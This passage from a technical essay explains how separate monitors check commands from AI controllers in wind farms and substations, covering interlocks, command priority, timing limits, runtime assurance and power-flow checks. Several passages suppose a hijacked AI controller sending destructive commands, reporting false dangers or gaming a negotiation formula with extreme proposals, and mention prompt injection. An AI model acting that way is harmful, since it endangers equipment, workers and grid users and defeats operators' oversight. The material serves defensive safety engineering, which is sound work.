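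| Wrong duration | The blades turn too far, and the rotor takes in more power than the generator can remove | Limit the speed of the movement and stop it at the approved angle |

The rule about load needs more work, because a turbine would never start if its blades could turn only under load. In a normal start, the blades turn partway toward the power-producing angle, the rotor gathers speed without load, the generator connects, and the blades turn the rest of the way. The monitor therefore needs a separate rule for each stage of blade movement. From 90° down to an intermediate start-up angle, it allows movement without load as long as the rotor stays below a set speed. Below that angle, it allows movement only while the generator is connected and producing torque.

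The monitor must also keep checking after it approves the command. The blades take about 11 seconds to turn from 90° to 0°, and if the generator loses its load at any point on the way, they have to turn back towards 90°. The monitor should never block or delay a movement in that direction, because it may be an emergency stop.

One command needs about eight rules, which depend on the rotor speed, blade angles, generator torque, wind speed, maintenance lock and age of the message. Each rule is simple enough for an engineer to read and test. The wind limit is probably the least reliable, because the rotor disturbs the air around the wind gauge. A turbine's other commands need their own rules, so the full set will be much longer.

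### A precedent from flight testing

Hobbs and colleagues did this kind of analysis for a planned flight test and describe it as the first use of STPA on a neural-network controller with runtime assurance. Runtime assurance is the aviation counterpart of a command monitor. A separate program checks the controller's commands during operation and replaces unsafe ones. In the test, a neural network would steer an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one, while the runtime assurance program would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area. A further monitor would disconnect both programs if the aircraft exceeded limits on quantities such as speed and roll, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

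The analysts identified five kinds of loss and six hazards, then examined the signals between the components. Many of the resulting requirements concerned the runtime assurance program, because it can also send a destructive command. It might send a speed in feet per second to a component that uses knots, so the analysis requires matching units. If the neural network sends nothing, the program should base its response on the last command it received. If it can't find a safe command, it should alert the pilot. It has to finish each calculation within part of its time slot, and it should intervene only when necessary.

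The analysis also exposed gaps in the design, and the team added several signals between the pilots, the neural network, the runtime assurance program and the data recorder. They found that someone could switch the runtime assurance off and back on when the aircraft was already too close to its neighbour, so they required a warning beforehand. An analysis of a turbine's monitor would need to cover similar cases, such as an engineer reconnecting the monitor while the rotor is already spinning too fast.

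This precedent suggests that engineers can derive a monitor's rules systematically. It can't show that the rules were complete, because the team analysed a hypothetical test before anyone had designed the system in detail.

### What the lists miss

The argument for a monitor depends on engineers being able to specify bad commands in advance. They largely can for a generator breaker, because the differences in voltage, frequency and phase angle between the generator and the grid distinguish a good closing from a bad one. Other hazards are harder to put into rules.

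Some hazards depend on how long a condition lasts. In the flight test, the neural network's aircraft could cross the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft quickly without much trouble, but staying there could cause wear or loss of control. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as a "soft" constraint, which they use to train the neural network but don't enforce. Their runtime assurance program has no information about the turbulence, so the safety pilot has to watch for it. Similarly, a turbine's rotor can often pass briefly through a speed that makes the tower vibrate at its natural frequency, but staying at that speed wears the structure out. A monitor could limit the time spent at that speed, once engineers had chosen the limit. If they leave this hazard out of the monitor, an unstaffed wind farm has no equivalent of the safety pilot to notice it.

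Analysts also assume that some conditions won't occur. The team assumed the flight test would take place in daylight and clear weather, with no hostile interference, although its list of dangerous scenarios includes a malicious takeover. It also expected the pilots or ground crew to notice any unforeseen condition and end the test. A power plant runs at night, in storms and possibly under attack, so its analysts can't make these assumptions.

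A check can also miss a hazard that is on the list. Nagpal and colleagues describe a case from December 2021, when a crew at BC Hydro was testing a generator after replacing equipment. An installer had wired a small transformer backwards, which inverted one of the voltage signals used to connect the generator. Voltages that were exactly opposed therefore appeared to be in step. The automatic synchroniser, the dial that operators use for manual connection and the synchronism-check relay all relied on this signal, so the same error affected all three.

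On 3 December the crew connected the generator out of step. Another generator tripped, which the crew blamed on a configuration error in that machine's controls and a slightly mistimed closing. Four days later, to be more careful, they closed the breaker manually when the dial showed a perfect match, but the generator was exactly 180° out of phase. The current peaked at 232,000 amperes. Several protection functions detected the disturbance, but none tripped, and the crew finished a 30-hour test before they suspected anything. An earlier test should have revealed the wiring error, but a worker had missed a measurement, and a report template from another generator had filled the gap with perfect values.

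Later inspections found no damage, though the engineers couldn't determine how much of the equipment's life the two events had used up. The rule in the relay was correct throughout. A hazard analysis should therefore record where the measurements for each rule come from and what would happen if those measurements were wrong.

It is less clear how often a learned controller reaches states that the analysts never considered. The AI controllers at the Yokkaichi chemical plant and in commercial cooling systems offer some indirect evidence. Both went beyond what people were used to, with no reported harm. The cooling controller also settled right at its 45°F limit, where a person might have left a margin, so a small error in a limit matters more with such a controller.

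Engineers can reduce the problem by specifying where the AI may operate instead of listing everything it might do wrong. In the flight test, the outer monitor would confine the aircraft to a smaller range of conditions than it can normally fly in, and Hobbs and colleagues require the runtime assurance to work throughout that range. The analysts then don't need to predict the neural network's behaviour, but they do need to understand every state inside the boundary. Simple limits on each quantity aren't enough, because an aircraft can be at a permitted distance from its neighbour and still be approaching too fast to avoid a collision.

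A boundary also blocks good commands that lie outside it, as a 45°F limit on the chiller's setpoint would have. Hobbs and colleagues say that designers should decide what rates of missed dangers and false alarms are acceptable, but don't propose figures. For a wind turbine, a narrow boundary would reduce output somewhat, while a wider one would leave engineers with more states to analyse.

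## When commands conflict

Commands conflict when each is acceptable alone but they are unacceptable together, or in the order in which they arrive. A monitor that checks one command at a time will approve all of them. There are four kinds of conflict:

- Opposite orders reach one actuator. An AI controller tells a battery to discharge while another program tells it to charge.
- Two devices end up in incompatible states. A breaker connects a line to the grid while an earth switch connects the same line to the ground.
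- Two controllers pursue different goals. One raises a wind farm's output to earn more, the other lowers it to spare the gearboxes, and the output swings up and down.
- A late command overtakes a newer one. An old order to produce 55 MW arrives after a new limit of 40 MW, and the farm follows the old order.

Every AI controller adds another source of commands. *Novel paradigms for advanced distribution grid energy management* (2017) reports that controllers with different objectives can conflict when they share actuators without coordination, and that the usual remedy is to trust one central body to approve every command. A command monitor could fill this role, but only if it also receives the commands from people and conventional automation.

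### Interlocks in a substation

An interlock is a rule that blocks an action while a stated condition holds. Substations use interlocks mainly to prevent incompatible states, and Energy Queensland's *Standard for Interlocking* (2023), from an Australian network company, shows how. Three devices matter here. A breaker can interrupt a large current. A disconnector makes a physical gap in the circuit but can't safely interrupt load current. An earth switch connects the line to the ground so that people can work on it. To earth a line:

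1. The breaker opens and interrupts the current.
2. The disconnector opens. The interlock blocks this step until the breaker is open.
3. A detector confirms that the line has no voltage.
4. The interlock allows the earth switch to close.
5. While the earth switch stays closed, the interlock stops the breaker from closing.

If someone tries to open the disconnector while the breaker is closed, the interlock must block the attempt rather than trip the breaker to make it safe. A command monitor should probably also refuse a conflicting command, because changing other equipment to accommodate it could create a new conflict.

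Some interlocks work within one bay, the equipment for a single line or transformer. Others work between bays and send each one a "block" or "allow" signal. Older substations carry these signals on separate wires, while newer ones use IEC 61850, an international standard for communication between substation devices. In Energy Queensland's design, a controller in each bay reads the switch positions and broadcasts them in short messages called GOOSE, and a station-wide device combines them. This lets engineers change an interlock without rewiring, though they have to retest every device they change.

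The interlock must also handle faults in its inputs. Suppose an earth switch reports its position through a contact that carries a signal only when the switch is closed. If the wire breaks while the switch is closed, the switch appears to be open, and the interlock may let the breaker close onto an earthed line. Energy Queensland therefore requires two opposite contacts where the switch has them. A healthy switch always gives one signal, so two missing signals indicate a fault.

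The right response to a fault depends on the command. If the earth switch's position is in doubt, the interlock blocks the breaker from closing but still allows the earth switch to close, because a repair crew needs the earth connection. If the link to a substation at the far end of a line fails, Energy Queensland lets staff operate the local equipment without the remote check. This keeps the local substation operable, but losing the link removes a safeguard, whatever the cause.

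These interlocks are not built to the standard of a safety instrumented system. Energy Queensland says its suppliers' devices do not conform to the Australian functional safety standard. If an interlock fails, Energy Queensland relies on operating procedures, and then on equipment that can contain an electrical arc.

### Reserving a device before operating it

Interlocks can also fail because their information is slightly old. SEL, a maker of protection relays, notes that the receiver of a digital signal must assume nothing has changed since the last message. One of SEL's links repeats its signals every 2 milliseconds, and the receiver can detect when the messages stop. But ABB's *Application manual* for its substation controllers warns that switch positions are briefly uncertain even on a fast network.

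Suppose a breaker and an earth switch in different bays are both open. One bay's controller receives "close the breaker", detects that the earth switch is open, and approves. At the same moment, the other controller receives "close the earth switch", detects that the breaker is open, and also approves. Each check is correct, but together the two commands cause a short circuit. ABB prevents this with a reservation that lets only one device in a bay or station operate at a time. The second controller has to wait, and when it then checks the breaker, it finds it closed.

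IEC 61850 offers a related safeguard called select-before-operate, which WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model* describes:

1. The sender selects a device, such as a breaker. One version also requires the sender to state the intended position.
2. The system reserves the device for that sender for a fixed time.
3. The sender issues the operate command within that time, or cancels.
4. The reservation ends when the command finishes or the time runs out.

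Schneider Electric's *Control Models* describes an "enhanced security" version, in which the device also reports whether the operation succeeded. ABB's manual lists this version as the normal setting for breakers, disconnectors and earth switches.

Select-before-operate prevents opposite orders from reaching a breaker at the same time, but it favours whoever selects first, and an AI controller will usually be faster than a person. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* specifies that only the sender that selected a device can change its state, so an operator might have to wait until the AI's reservation expires. Operators therefore need a way to override the AI, and protection trips should never have to wait for a reservation.

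### Commands that arrive late

Suppose an AI controller sends a 55 MW target at 12:00:00 and the grid operator sends a 40 MW limit ten seconds later. If the network delays the AI's message by 15 seconds, a farm controller that follows the last message it received will raise output to 55 MW.

An expiry time prevents this. If the target is valid for only ten seconds, the farm controller discards it on arrival. Numbering the messages also works, but only for messages from the same sender. To put commands from different senders in order, a monitor has to compare their timestamps, and the senders' clocks may disagree. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) accounts for this by considering every time at which an event could have happened, given the largest possible difference between clocks. If two clocks can differ by 2 seconds, a monitor can't determine which of two commands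 issued one second apart came first, so it has to choose between them by priority.

Engineers can look for such problems before installation. *Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments* (2025) presents a mathematical model of communicating programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in which the user can set the shortest and longest delay for each message.

Targets should expire, but restrictions generally shouldn't. When a 55 MW target expires, fallback control can take over. If the grid operator's 40 MW limit expired because the link to the operator had failed, the farm would raise its output while the operator couldn't tell it to stop. A maintenance lock should last until the technician removes it.

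### A wind farm with three instructions

Suppose a wind farm has twelve 5 MW turbines and enough wind to run them all at full power. The grid operator has set a limit of 40 MW, an AI optimiser requests 55 MW, and a technician has locked turbine 7 for maintenance.

All three instructions put a ceiling on output, so the farm can satisfy them all by following the lowest. This is lowest-value selection:

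P = min(L, T, 5n),

where L is the grid limit, T the AI's target and n the number of unlocked turbines. Here P is the lowest of 40, 55 and 55, which is 40 MW. Each of the eleven unlocked turbines produces 3.64 MW, and turbine 7 produces nothing.

| Situation | Grid limit (MW) | AI target (MW) | Unlocked turbines | Farm setpoint (MW) | Each unlocked turbine (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three instructions apply | 40 | 55 | 11 | 40 | 3.64 |
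| AI asks for less than the limit | 40 | 30 | 11 | 30 | 2.73 |
| Technicians lock five turbines | 40 | 55 | 7 | 35 | 5.00 |
| Grid operator lifts the limit | None | 55 | 11 | 55 | 5.00 |
| AI target expires; fallback control uses the remaining limits | 40 | None | 11 | 40 | 3.64 |
| Link to the grid operator fails | 40 (last value) | 55 | 11 | 40 | 3.64 |

Checking each command separately would approve all of them. The farm can produce 60 MW, so the grid limit of 40 MW and the AI's target of 55 MW are both valid setpoints, and the lock is valid too. If the AI's target arrived last, the farm would exceed the grid limit by 15 MW.

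The farm controller can also leave out the lock when it divides up the total. If it shares 40 MW equally among all twelve turbines, each receives a setpoint of 3.33 MW. The eleven that can run produce 36.7 MW, so the farm loses 3.3 MW of permitted output. More seriously, turbine 7 has received an order to produce power while someone may be working in its hub. The lock therefore has to work at the turbine as well as in the farm controller's calculation.

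Commercial equipment already accepts competing limits. Beckhoff's *Active power controller* has two inputs for external limits, for example from the grid operator and from a company that sells the plant's electricity. An AI optimiser could supply one of these limits instead.

### When the lowest value is wrong

Choosing the lowest value works only when every instruction sets an upper limit. When a grid is short of power, its frequency falls and generators may have to produce more, so the farm needs a fixed order of priority among instructions.

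The EU's network code for generators, Regulation 2016/631, which EUR-Lex publishes, requires owners to arrange their protection and control devices in this order:

1. Protection of the network and the generator.
2. Synthetic inertia, a rapid response that imitates the steadying effect of a heavy rotor, where it applies.
3. Frequency control.
4. Power restriction.
5. Limits on how fast power may change.

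Suppose that the grid frequency drops from 50 Hz to 49.6 Hz. The farm has to respond below 49.8 Hz with a "droop" of 5%, which means that a 5% fall in frequency would call for a 100% rise in power. Both settings are within the code's permitted ranges. Measured from its current 40 MW, the farm's increase is

(0.2 / 50) / 0.05 × 40 = 3.2 MW.

Frequency control ranks above power restriction, so on a plain reading of the code the farm should go to 43.2 MW despite the 40 MW limit. A monitor that always chose the lowest value would hold back 3.2 MW when the grid needed it. But if the grid operator set the limit to protect an overloaded line, the extra power could worsen the overload. The monitor needs the reason for the limit as an input, or the operator needs to agree in advance which instruction takes priority.

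These rules may soon change. The European Commission published a draft revision on 8 July 2026, and BDEW, the German energy industry association, responded to it in *Review of the Network Code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026). In *Wind & Solar Track*, Giner Folqués of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, expects the revised code to enter into force in late 2026 or early 2027. A monitor that enforces the code will need updates, so someone other than the AI must have the authority to make them.

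### Timing rules across several controllers

Detecting a conflict may require data from several controllers. In the wind farm, the substation's remote terminal unit receives the grid limit, the farm controller measures total output, and turbine 7's PLC registers the lock.

*A Framework for Runtime Safety of Industrial Control Systems Through Runtime Verification* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor for such cases. The monitor collects data through OPC UA, a communication standard that works across different makers' equipment, and checks it against formal rules while the plant runs. The method is non-intrusive, which should make it easier to add to an existing plant.

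The rules treat each signal as a stream, a series of values over time, and can cover triggers, durations and timeouts. For the wind farm, engineers might write:

- Trigger: when a technician locks a turbine, the farm controller must remove it from the power allocation.
- Duration: output must stay at or below 40 MW for as long as the limit applies.
- Timeout: output must fall to 40 MW within 60 seconds after the limit arrives.

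When the plant breaks a rule, the framework can apply a correction meant to preserve or restore safety. For example, if output were still 55 MW after 60 seconds, the framework might resend the 40 MW setpoint. But a correction is itself a command, so it can arrive late or conflict with other commands, and it needs its own place in the priority order.

Li and colleagues report that in general case studies their framework handled mixed equipment, complex timing and cooperation between controllers better than existing methods. This supports the idea that one monitor can check rules across several PLCs, but it doesn't show that the corrections are fast enough for a turbine. Earlier work from the same university, *Programmable Logic Controllers Past Linear Temporal Logic for Monitoring Applications* (2022), found that its monitoring took very little time and memory. A framework that communicates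 over a network must also allow for message delays.

### Experiments with conflicting AI agents

Different goals are harder to reconcile than different limits, because both controllers may be making reasonable requests. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, in which two language-model agents shared two diesel generators and two batteries on a simulated local grid. The cost agent proposed running the diesels at 0.6 MW and discharging the batteries at 0.34 MW. The resilience agent, which aimed to save fuel and battery charge for emergencies, proposed using no diesel power and charging the batteries at 0.34 MW.

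The team ran 20 trials of each of three methods. In one, the agents negotiated directly. In another, a third language-model agent mediated. The last method used a fixed formula to calculate a compromise c from the agents' latest proposals:

c = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ,

where xᵢ is agent i's proposal and wᵢ its weight. After the first round, the weight is the distance from the agent's original proposal to the previous compromise, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that compromise. An agent that has halved the distance therefore counts double.

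Poudel and colleagues scored the results from 0, the worst outcome for an agent, to 1, the best:

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat the simple midpoint. Direct negotiation got the most out of the equipment, but its results varied more between trials and shared the compromise less evenly. In one trial with the fixed formula, the agents failed to agree within ten rounds because the resilience agent would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. Negotiation therefore still needs a fixed rule to end it, and in this trial the system used the last calculated compromise.

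Compromise works for preferences but not for safety limits. The midpoint between the wind farm's 40 MW limit and the AI's 55 MW target is 47.5 MW, which exceeds the limit. Poudel and colleagues gave their agents a tool that searches only feasible setpoints, so conventional constraints kept the compromises within limits. In a real plant, a monitor should still check whatever the agents agree on.

The experiment simulated one hour with synthetic data, and neither agent was faulty or hijacked. A hijacked agent might exploit the formula by starting with an extreme proposal, because the formula rewards an agent for how far it moves.

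Other experiments provide less evidence about conflict. *EcoNet* (2025) is a proof of concept in which two agents control the heating, cooling and battery of a one-room house. *Grid-Agent* (2025) divides one task among specialised agents, whose common goal avoids some conflicts.

Even a single agent can issue a command that conflicts with one it gave earlier. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which changes a simulated network, recalculates the power flows, and tries again if it finds a problem. The developers tested it on 39 failure scenarios. Failed attempts do no damage in a simulator, but on a real grid every intermediate state has to be safe, so a monitor would need to check each step before the agent takes it.

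### Protecting the machine or supporting the grid

Sometimes a generator has to stop to avoid damage while the grid needs it to keep running.

The case for protecting the machine first is that a broken generator can't support the grid either, and it may be out of service for months, as was the steam turbine generator damaged in December 2020. A failing machine can also injure people nearby. Protection equipment can measure the danger to its own machine directly but has little information about the rest of the grid.

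The argument for putting the grid first is that a disturbance affects many generators at once. If many of them disconnect to avoid minor stress, the shortage gets worse and the remaining generators come under more strain. A little wear costs far less than a blackout. Owners pay for repairs to their own machines but not for most of the harm from a blackout, which gives them a reason to set protection to disconnect too readily.

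The EU code gives electrical protection precedence over operational controls, but it also requires larger generators to be able to stay connected, without reducing power, while voltage and frequency remain within specified limits. The owner and the grid operator have to agree on the protection settings and any change to them. This arrangement seems sensible because people can weigh the risks to the machine and the grid in advance, and the equipment then only has to compare a measurement with the agreed limit.

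When the conflict is over wear on one turbine, the farm may be able to meet the power command by shifting some of that turbine's output to the others. *A hierarchical supervisory wind power plant controller* proposes a controller that follows the operator's power command while reducing the loads that turbulence puts on individual turbines. In the 40 MW example, one heavily loaded turbine could produce 1 MW less if the other ten each produced 0.1 MW more.

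An AI controller may also cut output to protect a machine. A monitor should treat this as an ordinary command that ranks below the grid operator's instructions, and leave emergency stops to the protection system. Otherwise a false sensor reading, or a hijacked AI that reports a false danger, could shut down a healthy wind farm.

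## How a separate monitor judges a command

A hazard analysis supplies the monitor's rules, and an order of priority settles conflicts between senders. The monitor runs each command through a series of checks, which range from comparing two numbers to simulating what the equipment will do next.

### From free text to a typed command

A language-model agent might write, "Ease turbine 7 down to about 60%, the gearbox is running warm." A monitor with fixed rules has no way to compare this sentence with a limit. The sentence must first become a typed command, a record with fixed fields that each accept only certain values:

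| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender | AI optimiser |
| Device | Turbine 7 |
| Command type | Power cap |
| Value and unit | 3.0 MW |
| Time issued | 12:00:00 |
| Time of expiry | 12:05:00 |

Filling in the fields settles questions that the sentence left open. "60%" could refer to the turbine's rated power or to its present output, and the record doesn't allow "about". The agent can fill in the record itself, because the monitor rejects any record with a missing field or an unlisted value. The remark about the gearbox can go into a log for engineers, but the monitor doesn't use it in its decision. Accepting only numbers and listed names also protects the monitor from prompt injection, because it can't follow instructions hidden in text.

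A valid record can still contain the wrong command, for example if the agent enters 0.3 MW instead of 3.0 MW, or turbine 9 instead of turbine 7. The monitor can determine whether such a command would cause damage, but not whether anyone intended it.

An early project in offshore wind filtered a language model's answers. In *Safety Monitoring for Large Language Models*, Rothon, Walker and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama on maintenance records from the energy company EDF. A wind farm can produce hundreds of alarms a day, and their agent interprets a sequence of alarms and recommends repairs. One filter turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its distance from a set of predefined unsafe concepts. Another compares the answer with other randomly generated sentences to detect procedures that the model has made up.

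These filters suit repair advice, which a technician reads before acting. They would be a poor check on commands, because "open the breaker" and "close the breaker" differ by only one word but have opposite effects.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, reports that research on such filters has since expanded from checking content towards checking physical actions. It notes that a safety filter works only if the action, the state of the machine and the limits are all in a form it can evaluate. The review covers eleven lines of research, mainly on robots and vehicles, and concludes that none of them supplies a complete check between an AI model and the machine it controls.

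### The checks in order

Once the command has a fixed form, the monitor can check it in this order:

1. Authenticated source. A cryptographic signature shows who sent the command and that nobody altered it on the way.
2. Permitted command type. The AI optimiser may set power caps, so the monitor rejects any command from it to open a breaker or edit a control program.
3. Value range. A cap of 3 MW lies between zero and the turbine's rated 5 MW.
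4. Rate of change. A drop from 5 MW to 3 MW may be acceptable over 30 seconds but not in one step. The monitor also adds up recent changes, so that the AI can't exceed the limit through many small ones.
5. Permissives and interlocks. Turbine 7 has no maintenance lock, and its generator is connected.
6. Fresh and plausible measurements. Each reading is recent, physically possible and consistent with the others. If the rotor turns at 12.1 revolutions per minute, for example, the generator behind the gearbox should turn at about 1,174.
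7. Prediction. The rotor will stay below its speed limit while the command takes effect, even if the generator suddenly loses its load.

The monitor runs the quick checks first, which saves computing time and lets it reject a forged command or an impossible value even when it has lost its sensors. Permissives depend on sensor readings, so the monitor should not act on them until it has confirmed the readings are fresh and plausible.

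*Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks in Power Grids* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2018) reports that many SCADA protocols have neither authentication nor encryption. An intruder on such a network can change the content of a command while keeping its format correct. Even where commands are signed, signatures only exclude outsiders, because a hijacked AI controller would still sign its destructive commands properly.

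Old or uncertain readings call for a wider safety margin. Or gives the rule that a monitor should approve an action only if it would be safe in every state that the machine might actually be in:

max c(a, s) ≤ 0, over all s in U,

where a is the action, s a possible state, U the set of states consistent with the evidence, and c the amount by which the action would exceed a limit. In one of the examples, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including its reaction time and a margin. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres that the robot can confirm as clear, the monitor should block the movement, however confident the AI model is. As a reading gets older, U grows, and the monitor has to refuse more commands.

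### Explicit and implicit monitoring

Prediction is the hardest check, because equipment can be within all its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the available controls can keep the system within its limits permanently. In the paper's example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time.

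In explicit monitoring, engineers calculate the safe set in advance and describe it with a function h. A state x is safe if

h(x) ≥ 0.

For a car at distance d from a wall, approaching at speed v with brakes that can slow it at a rate b, the function is

h = 2bd − v².

If b is 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop, so h is negative at any shorter distance. The monitor only has to evaluate one short formula during operation, so it is fast and easy to test.

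Finding h is the hard part. Hobbs and colleagues report that methods for calculating safe sets generally don't scale to complex systems with many variables. The sets these methods produce can also be much smaller than the true safe set, so a monitor that used one would be safe but would refuse many harmless commands.

Implicit monitoring needs no formula for the safe set. The monitor has a backup action, such as feathering, which means turning the blades out of the wind. It simulates the AI's command until the next moment at which it could intervene, then simulates the backup action from there. It approves the command only if the backup would still work. Adapted to a command monitor, the condition that Hobbs and colleagues give is

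φ(t; x⁺) ∈ A for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T; x⁺) ∈ B,

where x⁺ is the predicted state after the command has run, φ(t; x⁺) is the state after a further t seconds of the backup action, A is the constraint set, and B is a smaller set of states that engineers already know to be safe. For a turbine, B might contain the states in which the blades are feathered and the rotor is slowing down.

Simulating a few seconds is usually practical even for a complicated machine. If engineers replace a part, they can update the simulation without recalculating a whole safe set. But the method depends on an accurate forecast, and small errors in the starting measurements can matter more as the simulated period gets longer. The simulation also checks the machine's state only at separate instants, so it could miss a brief violation between them. Shorter time steps reduce this risk.

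Computer scientists face the same choice with "shields", which are monitors for AI systems that learn by trial and error. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues explain in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) that a shield calculated in advance has to cover every action in every reachable state. This takes too much computing time and storage in a large environment and is impossible in a partly unknown one. A shield that analyses only the next few steps during operation avoids the problem, but the version they describe has no guaranteed maximum computing time. It therefore suits systems that can safely wait for an answer, such as a cooling plant that receives a command every five minutes, but not a rotor that has just lost its load.

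When the environment is uncertain, some shields calculate the probability that an action will remain safe, and block the action if that probability is below a threshold. The threshold determines how much risk is accepted, so in a power plant, the people responsible for safety should set it.

Neither kind of monitor examines how the AI arrived at a command. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the monitor therefore gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and engineers needn't repeat the work whenever the controller changes. This is a strong practical argument for a monitor if a vendor regularly retrains its AI. Hobbs and colleagues also say that engineers still need some confidence in the controller when they use such a monitor.

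One such monitor has already overridden a human controller. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed a reliable measurement of the aircraft's position and a backup manoeuvre that would work, but it didn't need to establish what was wrong with the pilot.

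### How long a wind turbine allows

A monitor can have very little time to judge a command. *Definition of a 5-MW Reference Wind Turbine for Offshore System Development* (Jonkman, Butterfield and colleagues, 2009) specifies a hypothetical turbine that researchers use as a common basis for simulations. It has a 126-metre rotor and reaches its full 5 MW in a wind of 11.4 metres per second, with the rotor turning at 12.1 revolutions per minute (1.267 radians per second).

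The rotor's speed follows from the balance of torques:

J · dω/dt = T<sub>aero</sub> − T<sub>gen</sub>,

where J is the inertia of the rotating parts, ω the rotor speed, T<sub>aero</sub> the torque from the wind and T<sub>gen</sub> the opposing torque from the generator. J is 43.78 million kg·m² for the rotor and generator together, a figure confirmed in *What's the exact meaning of HubIner?*, a discussion on the forum of the laboratory that defined the turbine.

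At full output, the generator delivers 5 MW and loses about 6% of its input as heat, so the rotor has to supply about 5.3 MW. Dividing this by 1.267 radians per second gives a torque of 4.18 million newton-metres. In a steady wind, the two torques balance. If the generator breaker opens, T<sub>gen</sub> drops to zero and the rotor accelerates at

dω/dt = 4.18 / 43.78 = 0.0955 radians per second squared,

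or 0.91 revolutions per minute every second. The turbine simulated by Zalkind and colleagues shuts down at 120% of rated speed, which here would be 14.5 revolutions per minute. If the blades don't move and the wind's torque stays constant, the rotor gets there in 2.65 seconds.

Feathering can prevent this, and it takes effect well before the blades reach 90°. The exact effect depends on the shape of the blades and the wind. For a rough estimate, suppose that the wind's torque falls steadily to zero over the first 12° of movement. At 8° per second this takes 1.5 seconds, during which the rotor gains half as much speed as it would under full torque, or 0.68 revolutions per minute. The latest moment at which the blades can start to move is therefore

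(14.52 − 12.10 − 0.68) / 0.91 = 1.9 seconds

after the load disappears. If the torque took 20° of movement to reach zero, the limit would be 1.4 seconds. A gust would shorten it further.

Every delay uses up part of these 1.9 seconds. Suppose the speed reading is 0.1 seconds old, the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to decide, the message takes 0.2 seconds to reach the pitch drive, and the drive takes 0.2 seconds to respond. The total is 0.6 seconds, which leaves 1.3 seconds.

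The same calculation gives an explicit limit on rotor speed. For a total delay of D seconds, a rotor speed of N revolutions per minute is acceptable if

h = 14.52 − N − 0.91 × (D + 0.75) ≥ 0.

The 0.75 seconds is half the time that the torque takes to reach zero.

| Total delay (seconds) | Highest acceptable rotor speed (revolutions per minute) | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.7 | 113% |
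| 0.6 | 13.3 | 110% |
| 1.9 | 12.1 | 100% |
| 5.0 | 9.3 | 77% |

Suppose an AI controller requests a rotor speed of 112%, or 13.6 revolutions per minute. This is below the shutdown threshold, so the command would pass a simple range check. But if the turbine lost its load, a delay of 0.6 seconds would let the rotor reach 14.8 revolutions per minute, and the turbine would shut down. The monitor should refuse the command while the turbine is still running normally. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it could approve the same command.

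An implicit monitor would simulate the loss of load using the present wind and blade angle. In a light wind, it could allow a higher speed than the fixed formula does. But the turbine's wind gauge is unreliable, so the simulation might start from the wrong torque. For this hazard, a fixed limit based on the strongest torque engineers expect is probably better.

The last row of the table applies to a monitor in a control centre that receives data every five seconds. Such a monitor would have to hold the rotor at 77% of its rated speed to be ready for a loss of load. The overspeed check therefore has to run inside the turbine.

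### Checking what a command will do to the grid

A command that is safe for a turbine or breaker may still overload a power line elsewhere. Lin and colleagues tested a monitor that detects this by calculating the power flow, which is the power each line will carry after the command takes effect.

The calculation relies on the fact that the power entering each substation must equal the power leaving it. For substation i,

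P<sub>i</sub><sup>gen</sup> − P<sub>i</sub><sup>load</sup> = Σ<sub>k</sub> V<sub>i</sub>V<sub>k</sub>(G<sub>ik</sub> cos(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>k</sub>) + B<sub>ik</sub> sin(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>k</sub>)).

The left side is the power generated minus the power consumed at the substation. The right side is the total power flowing to the other substations k. This flow depends on the voltages V, their phase angles θ, and two electrical properties of the lines, G and B. A similar equation covers reactive power, which supports the voltage. When a breaker opens, G and B change, and the monitor solves the equations again. If any line would carry more than its limit, the command is dangerous.

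The monitor has to calculate a command's effect on the grid because the number of lines affected doesn't reliably predict an overload. In a simulation of the Polish transmission network, with 2,736 substations, opening ten lines at random seldom caused an overload, but opening three lines that were already heavily loaded did so in more than 90% of trials.

The equations have no direct solution, so a computer improves an initial guess step by step. To save time, Lin and colleagues started from the grid's last known state, accepted a slightly less precise answer, and limited the number of steps. On an ordinary desktop computer, the check took about 200 milliseconds for the Polish network. A faster method that simplifies the equations was much less accurate and missed 20% of the dangerous cases in a test system with 30 substations.

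The full method missed 0.01% of dangerous cases on average. Its highest false alarm rate was 0.78%, in the 30-substation system, and it produced no false alarms in the Polish network. The test system sent a switching command every 100 seconds on average, or 864 a day. At the highest rate, about seven of these a day would trigger false alarms, which is probably too many for a control room. After each one, an operator has to turn off detection, send the command again and turn detection back on, which leaves a gap in the protection.

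These figures measure agreement with a slower and more precise calculation, not with the behaviour of a real grid. The check also covers only steady overloads. A power system can lose synchronism after a command and never settle into a steady state. Lin and colleagues say that detecting this requires other methods. A search for overloaded lines also would not necessarily reveal the shortage of power if an AI cut every wind farm in a region to 60%.

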